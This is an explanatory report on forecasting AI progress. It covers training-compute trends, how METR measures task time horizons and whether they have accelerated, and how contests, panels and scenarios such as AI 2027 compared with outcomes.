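Whether computing power can be forecast accurately enough depends on the horizon. Most of the capacity that will be added in the next year or two is already under construction, which makes it easier to forecast. For 2030, Epoch AI estimates from chip production that the largest possible training run could use from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that 50-fold range equals only about two and a half years of growth.

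### What could bend the trend

Training compute grows fivefold a year, while new computing power grows 2.5-fold. Longer training runs make up part of the difference. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Training runs for the largest models should reach that limit around 2027.

The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a company uses 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its capacity grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share passes half during the fourth year. After that, its capacity cannot grow much faster than the total for long. Epoch AI expects the top companies to reach this limit within a few years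 unless chip production speeds up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that at the present growth rate the largest runs would use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030. At 2.5-fold annual growth, they would use about 100 times more.

Spending is similarly limited. The cost of the largest training runs rises about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost over $500 billion in five years. If its budget grew only as fast as the hyperscalers' spending, it would reach about $14 billion.

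AI spending shows signs of strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's page *AI data centers* projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Spending has passed $700 billion, which Goldman Sachs equated with the peak of the 1990s telecom boom. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that investment, relative to wear on existing equipment, is even more intense than in the dot-com years, but without the fragile financing of that time. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

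The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A forecaster can wait a few quarters to find out. Companies have already ordered most of the chips they will train on next year, so a slowdown in sales now would affect the largest training runs later.

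### What the number now measures

Until about 2024, nearly all of a language model's training compute went into initial training, in which the model learns to predict text. Companies have since greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. They also spend more on running finished models, which can work through a problem at length before answering.

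Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo programs from its preferred trend partly because they used most of their training compute to generate their own data by playing simulated games. Reinforcement learning also uses much of its compute to generate the model's own attempts, so a rule that removed odd cases in 2024 would now remove some of the most important models.

The largest training run also takes up a smaller share of a company's computing power than it used to. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to running models for users, a larger share than in 2024. Most of its research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Two companies with equally large runs can therefore differ widely in how much they spend on finding better methods.

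Counting calculations is becoming a less reliable way to measure computing power, because running a model depends heavily on how fast chips can read memory and exchange data, which the count leaves out. Epoch AI built a separate index to account for this. Its *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing power grew 2.6-fold.

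Training compute can stay on its trend while its relation to what models can do changes. No test on the compute series could detect such a structural break, which would mislead anyone who forecasts abilities from compute alone.

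## The faster growth of measured AI abilities since 2024

A model's abilities are harder to measure than its training compute, because most tests have a maximum score, and results flatten near it even if models keep improving. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a measure with no maximum, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. This length had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. METR's newer estimates of the doubling time range from 3 to 4.5 months. Part of the speedup comes from the tasks METR uses, and forecasters disagree about whether the rest will last.

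### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each one. METR pays skilled people to complete the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. An AI model attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

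Models fail more often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task, and the data determine h and β. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time:

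80 per cent time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 2 hours and β is 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is only about 12 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

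To estimate growth, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

### From seven months to less than four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found little sign of a break. Growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11 per cent of the rate since 2019. The paper also mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported this, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

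In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The table shows the doubling times in days.

| Models released | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The 196-day doubling time on the new tasks uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. Doubling every 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, and doubling every 89 days means 17-fold growth.

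In the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reported from it in The Information, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

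Each column of the table shows how the trend changes if the forecaster drops older models, and each row shows how it changes when METR swaps tasks. Keeping only models since 2024 cuts the doubling time by 87 days on the original tasks, and switching to the new tasks cuts it by another 20 days.

### Why the yardstick moves

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 between the two sets. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 per cent. Lowering the early estimates in a short record and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

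Long tasks are the weakest part of the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. Researchers estimated the lengths of the other 26. In a technical note from March 2026, METR calculates that about 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Even measured times are noisy, with 80 per cent of individual attempts within a factor of three.

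This noise inflates the best models' horizons. If many task lengths contain random errors, the longest estimates will tend to be too high, so a task listed at 20 hours may really take 8. A model that completes it then gets too much credit. Correcting for this might lower the newest models' 50 per cent horizons by around 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

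A model's measured time horizon also depends on the shape of its fitted curve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made its curve shallow. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length. The model's 50 per cent horizon therefore fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

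In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had made all the curves too shallow and raised recent models' estimated horizons. The correction lowered those estimates by up to 20 per cent. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours on the January tasks are unreliable.

None of these problems is large enough to explain the whole acceleration. Over two years, a doubling time of 110 days gives 6.6 doublings, and one of 196 days gives 3.7. To make the slower trend look like the faster one, METR would have to overstate the newest horizons about 7.5-fold relative to those of two years earlier. If the newest horizons were really 30 per cent shorter than measured, the doubling time would rise only from 110 days to about 119.

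### Testing for a break

A forecaster in March 2025 could have extrapolated either the long trend, with a doubling time of seven months, or the possible new one, with a doubling time of four months (the middle of METR's range). The table starts both extrapolations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out that February and had a horizon of 56 minutes on the original tasks. It lists the five models that set records during the rest of the year, with all horizons in minutes on those same tasks.

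| Model, release in 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April | 66 | 75 | 94 |
| Grok 4, July | 87 | 121 | 109 |
| GPT-5, August | 95 | 142 | 138 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | 134 | 257 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | 136 | 264 | 289 |

The slow trend was too low all five times, whereas the fast trend was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A run of errors in one direction suggests a shift, but all five forecasts start from the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose interval runs from 28 to 94 minutes. If its true horizon was 80 minutes, the slow trend would have been within about 15 per cent of the first four estimates and badly wrong only for Opus 4.5. By the end of 2025 the evidence for a break was good but not overwhelming.

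Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more thorough test. It fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to four measures of ability. The measures are the logarithm of METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale; an index of mathematics tests; and performance on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

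Epoch AI fitted the curves to an expanding window of data, tested their forecasts of later models, and ranked the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead. It also prepared the data in four ways. One of them interpolates between releases, because companies that release models more often can otherwise appear to be improving faster.

Three of the four measures accelerated. Two separate straight lines forecast these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so the break changed both the level and the slope of the trend. However, other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

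The two lines were drawn with hindsight. Nobody could have drawn the second one in June 2024, when Epoch AI's test on the ECI starts. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, three months later.

Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools, so companies' recent training may have helped less. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

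Another test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), found a much later break. It measures how well models design experiments. The model under test proposes experiments for eight AI research problems, and a second model, the same for every participant, writes the code and runs them. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and they score each model with a multiplier that shows how much computing it saves. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a result and the model needs 10, its multiplier is 2.

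Chow tests at successive release dates put the break at GPT-5.2, in December 2025. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.3. Searching over many dates requires the stricter sup-F thresholds, and the trend after the break is fitted to less than a year of releases.

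A better reason for caution is that, in the same runs, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating. Results in such research usually improve quickly at first and then slowly, so a slightly better researcher can reach a given result in far less time. The multiplier would then jump while the final score barely changed.

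*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that, unlike a thermometer, no scale of AI ability has units of constant size. Nobody can show that going from a one-hour to a two-hour time horizon is the same improvement as going from one week to two. A straight line on METR's logarithmic scale is exponential growth in hours. Whether progress has accelerated therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, although a bend in one series at a particular date still needs an explanation.

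### Faster progress at one company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's data. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, which includes models it has not released. Scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Estimates from different methods ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

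The public models alone could be read as showing one large jump at Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, with the same pace of growth before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out, and that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Public data could not separate a one-time jump (a level shift, in econometrics) from a lasting change in the pace of growth (a change of slope), and a forecaster would expect very different scores a year later in the two cases.

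Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic's scores had previously grown relatively slowly, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the field as a whole.

Epoch AI's own index shows no sign of a second acceleration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, a gain of 20 points in under 14 months. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra came out a little over a year after GPT-5 and scores 166, a gain of 16 points. This comparison uses only three models, but it shows how much the measured trend depends on the choice of index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's version contains more coding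 and more long autonomous tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics.

### A forecast for Claude Opus 4.6

By the end of January 2026, a forecaster had METR's three doubling times from the new tasks and a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about 75 days after Opus 4.5. The simplest forecasts of Opus 4.6's horizon are no change from Opus 4.5 and growth over those 75 days at each of the three rates. The last row of the table averages the number of doublings in the four forecasts.

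| Forecast method | Forecast, minutes | All tasks (719 minutes) ÷ forecast | Private tasks only (431 minutes) ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 320 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 417 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 476 | 1.51 | 0.91 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 574 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Average of the four | 437 | 1.65 | 0.99 |

METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Every forecast was too low, and the fastest trend came closest, as one would expect if the slope had changed and the shortest window reflected the change. But the ranking depends on a handful of tasks. Without the roughly 15 per cent of METR's tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, although most models' results hardly change. Against that lower figure, the trend since 2019 was off by 3 per cent and the average by 1 per cent, while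 the fastest trend was a third too high. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at their type of problem, so excluding them is not clearly better.

The uncertainty in the main estimate is much larger than the differences between the forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the no-change forecast of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) is at the lower edge of that interval. If the errors in the estimates for both models are as large as their intervals suggest, this result favours a doubling time of 89 days over one of 196 by only about 1.5 to 1. It should count for somewhat more, because both models were tested on the same tasks and their estimates share some errors.

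The starting figure also predates METR's March correction, while the 12-hour figure came after it. METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours before the correction, so using pre-correction figures for both makes all the forecasts look slightly worse.

The table extends the same forecasts, all starting from Opus 4.5, to two later models. Its values are in hours, and the release dates are approximate.

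| Forecast method | Claude Mythos Preview, 135 days | GPT-6 Astra, 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 8.6 | 15 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 10.9 | 26 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 15 | 55 |
| Average of the four | 9.3 | 19 |
| METR's estimate | probably above 16 | about 40 |

METR added Mythos Preview on the day it warned about estimates above 16 hours, so the model's estimate was presumably near or past that limit. All the forecasts were again too low. The outcome for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, falls between the two faster trends and implies a doubling about every 103 days since Opus 4.5.

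Averaging worked best on the British series but did not help here, because nearly all the errors were in the same direction. The average did worse than the two faster trends for both later models, largely because it included the no-change forecast. Leaving that forecast out raises the average for GPT-6 Astra from 19 hours to 28. A no-change forecast is a natural benchmark for an exchange rate, but it could not have been the most accurate here, because every AI model in the comparison was chosen for setting a record.

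The comparison for GPT-6 Astra also mixes two task sets, since Opus 4.5's 320 minutes come from the January tasks and GPT-6 Astra's working week from the November ones. If Opus 4.5 had reached eight hours on the November tasks, the 131-day trend would have forecast 39 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is almost exactly right. The test is good evidence that the 2019 to 2025 trend has become too slow, but it can't show whether the new doubling time is three months or four and a half.

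### Will the recent trend continue?

The argument for extending the trend line is that doing so has worked. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and the November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) lies between its January estimates of 89 and 131 days. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable fraction of companies' computing power. A company can raise that fraction quickly while it is small, but afterwards the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but no slowdown is visible yet, and the forecast period has another year to run.

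Others expect progress to speed up further because AI now does a growing share of AI research. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. On these figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

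There is little public evidence for this mechanism. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, its staff disagreed about AI's contribution, and METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Still, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 because of METR's report.

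Todd also argues that a model that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough to finish a task of several weeks may need little further improvement to finish one of several months. The horizon would then grow faster than exponentially at long task lengths, even if AI did no research.

Steady and accelerating growth are hard to tell apart early on. If every doubling takes 110 days, the time horizon grows 10-fold in a year and about 100-fold in two. If the first doubling takes 110 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon grows 14-fold in the first year, a difference well inside METR's margin of error. In two years it grows about 1,300-fold, and just after three years the calculation breaks down, because it fits infinitely many doublings into 1,100 days. A forecaster who waits for a year of clean data before choosing between the two cases will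 therefore have little time before they diverge widely.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same data are consistent with levelling off. A new technology often follows an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first, rises fastest at an inflection point halfway to its ceiling, and then flattens. They model a time horizon as the product of two such curves:

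horizon ∝ base ability × (1 + c × reasoning ability)

One paper proves that a product of S-curves with staggered inflection points can look exponential until the last one flattens. By its account, base models were levelling off by late 2024, when reasoning took over as the source of growth, so exponential growth will end unless a new breakthrough starts the next curve.

Ge and his co-authors fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past, and its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because they measured errors in minutes, on the same data they used for the fit. A ten-minute error then counts the same on a three-hour horizon as on a five-minute one, so the few longest horizons largely determine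 the total error. METR instead fits the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and his co-authors say that the two fits are not directly comparable, and that they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

The single curve failed almost at once. METR's estimates for o3 and Grok 4, released on either side of the curve's inflection point in June 2025, were 94 and 109 minutes on the original tasks. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at that point, so the ceiling was around 200 minutes. METR had already estimated 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December, before the paper appeared, and it published its estimate for Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date.

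The two-curve version stays consistent with the data for longer because its reasoning curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2026. From that day reasoning ability can at most double, and so can base ability, which passed its midpoint in November 2024, so the horizon could reach at most four times its June 2026 level. At one doubling every 110 days, it would get there in January 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November counts against this version, though a trend fitted over several years would barely change if growth slowed in the last few months.

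The broader idea that exponential growth needs a supply of new methods is harder to refute, because if horizons keep doubling, its supporters can always say that another curve has begun. The idea is a reason to assign some probability to a slowdown, much as Engel's switching model needed to allow for a state that had not yet occurred, but it does not predict when a slowdown would happen.

### Tasks with checkable answers

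All of these series measure tasks that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because the program can also give the reward. Epoch AI therefore warns that its three accelerating measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, may overstate progress elsewhere. METR's original paper found that models did worse on messier tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks.

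METR's November update included work that requires judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

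Companies have begun to publish figures on how long a task their staff can give an AI model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these with METR-style horizons that he extrapolates from ECI scores. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, his figure of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's, so OpenAI's is about 12 minutes.

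Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself. The long horizons are extrapolations, not METR measurements. An 80 per cent success rate is also hard to reach on real work, where some requests are vague or impossible. If a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over cannot succeed however good the model is, the model must complete all the others to reach 80 per cent. Anthropic, whose models are among the strongest, has not published comparable data. But a factor of 33 is too large for these causes alone to explain, and METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks do.

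For a forecaster, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If horizons on real work stay at one thirty-third of those on METR's tasks, they grow at the same rate but lag by about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. METR found trends of this kind in other fields, where horizons grew at similar rates from different starting levels. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolation implied. If he is right, horizons on real work are growing more slowly than those on METR's tasks, and a forecast based on METR's trend will be further off every month. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this or any other change in growth rate.

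## How well people have forecast AI progress

A forecaster extending METR's trend must choose which doubling time to use, and most published AI forecasts depend on similar judgements. Since 2021, several groups have collected AI forecasts through contests, panels and surveys, and enough of the questions have been resolved to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### The first contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on each of four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The professional forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and the outcome was 50.3. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1 per cent and the outcome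 was 67.5. Both results were outside their 90 per cent ranges. The forecasters came closer on video recognition, and they slightly overestimated progress on classifying deliberately altered images.

The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because the record score came out on the day the question closed. Had it come out a day later, the best score on the closing date would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecast would have been too high. The first bad failure would then have been the next year's forecast, which was 21 per cent by June 2023, when the outcome was 69.6 per cent.

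Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in July 2022. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters put MMLU far too low for the second year running. Steinhardt had listed the likely sources of improvement, such as larger models, and estimated what each would add. Most of them came about, although he had expected only some to. Two questions are too few to prove the method, but it lets others check the reasoning behind a forecast as well as the number.

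In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected answers to 172 questions about AI, climate, disease and nuclear weapons from 169 people. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have come due. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

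| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they may amount to a single surprise. If so, they favour the experts' view of AI by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, depending on which result is used. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

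Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individuals in neither group beat a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the trend. These simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual answers, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their low forecasts for AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

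### A survey that came close

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to forecast the following year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far from typical. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes:

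| Question | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
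| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two rows have two starting figures because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, as AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes. Someone who answered after the announcement had to predict a rise on FrontierMath from 24 to 40 per cent, rather than from 2 to 40 per cent, so the nearly perfect median is less impressive than it looks. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models that nobody tested might have scored higher.

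Revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

Forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, but it did. Many argued that models would struggle to invent new threats. They were probably right, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered models that help people with basic training to create known threats.

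### An expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent within weeks of the survey closing, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the test set had only 15 problems, so each one solved added about 7 points to the score. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the earlier leaders had solved one each.

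METR's 80 per cent time horizon is a better test. The longest horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the panel answered in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was above the public's forecast and about 20 minutes short of the other two.

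Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes 1.2 doublings. Over the 255 days from the start of the survey to the end of the year, that is about one doubling every seven months, which was METR's original trend. The faster doubling times that METR had published in January, 131 and 89 days, would have given 5.8 and 10.9 hours.

The panel expected even slower progress in the longer term. The median expert forecast an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030. If 3.4 hours was right for the end of 2026, the horizon would then take between two and a half and a little over three years to double. These are medians from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert held both views, but as a group they expected a sharp slowdown.

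### Mathematics

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces a survey from December 2024 of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports one of its results. The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, around 2054. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, as Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

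Other forecasters expected a solution sooner, though still not this soon. The median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median date was December 2035, but only 17 people had made forecasts, and the question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance by December 2027.

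A late median date can still leave some chance of an early solution. If the chance is the same every year, a median 30 years away implies 2.3 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent by September 2026. The LEAP figure implies about 6 per cent a year. On this rough reading, all of these forecasters gave an early solution a 4 to 7 per cent chance, so its arrival was a big surprise but does not show that their forecasts were wrong.

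Forecasting became easier once the change was visible. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the change to about mid-May 2026. That month an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician commenting in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet that no plateau was near and that solutions to many more hard problems would soon follow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of them.

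Todd expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those on FrontierMath, and finding something new. There is a gap, but he was wrong to expect that crossing it would take many years. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) estimates that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90 per cent of the time, but only ten of the 49 open problems on FrontierMath's list had been solved by the autumn, five of them by AI alone.

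### Forecasts that ran fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, compares its figures for 2025 with what happened and expresses each result as a pace. A pace of 0.5 means that progress was half as fast as in the scenario.

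Their overall figure in February was about 65 per cent, and by July they had raised it to about 75. The items differ widely:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
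- METR's 80 per cent horizon kept pace with the trajectory the group says it intended, but ran at 0.66 of the one it had published, which contained an error.

The total also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, which gave 58 to 66 per cent in February. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and the median was 84 per cent. They graded their own work, though they chose the method that gave the lowest figure.

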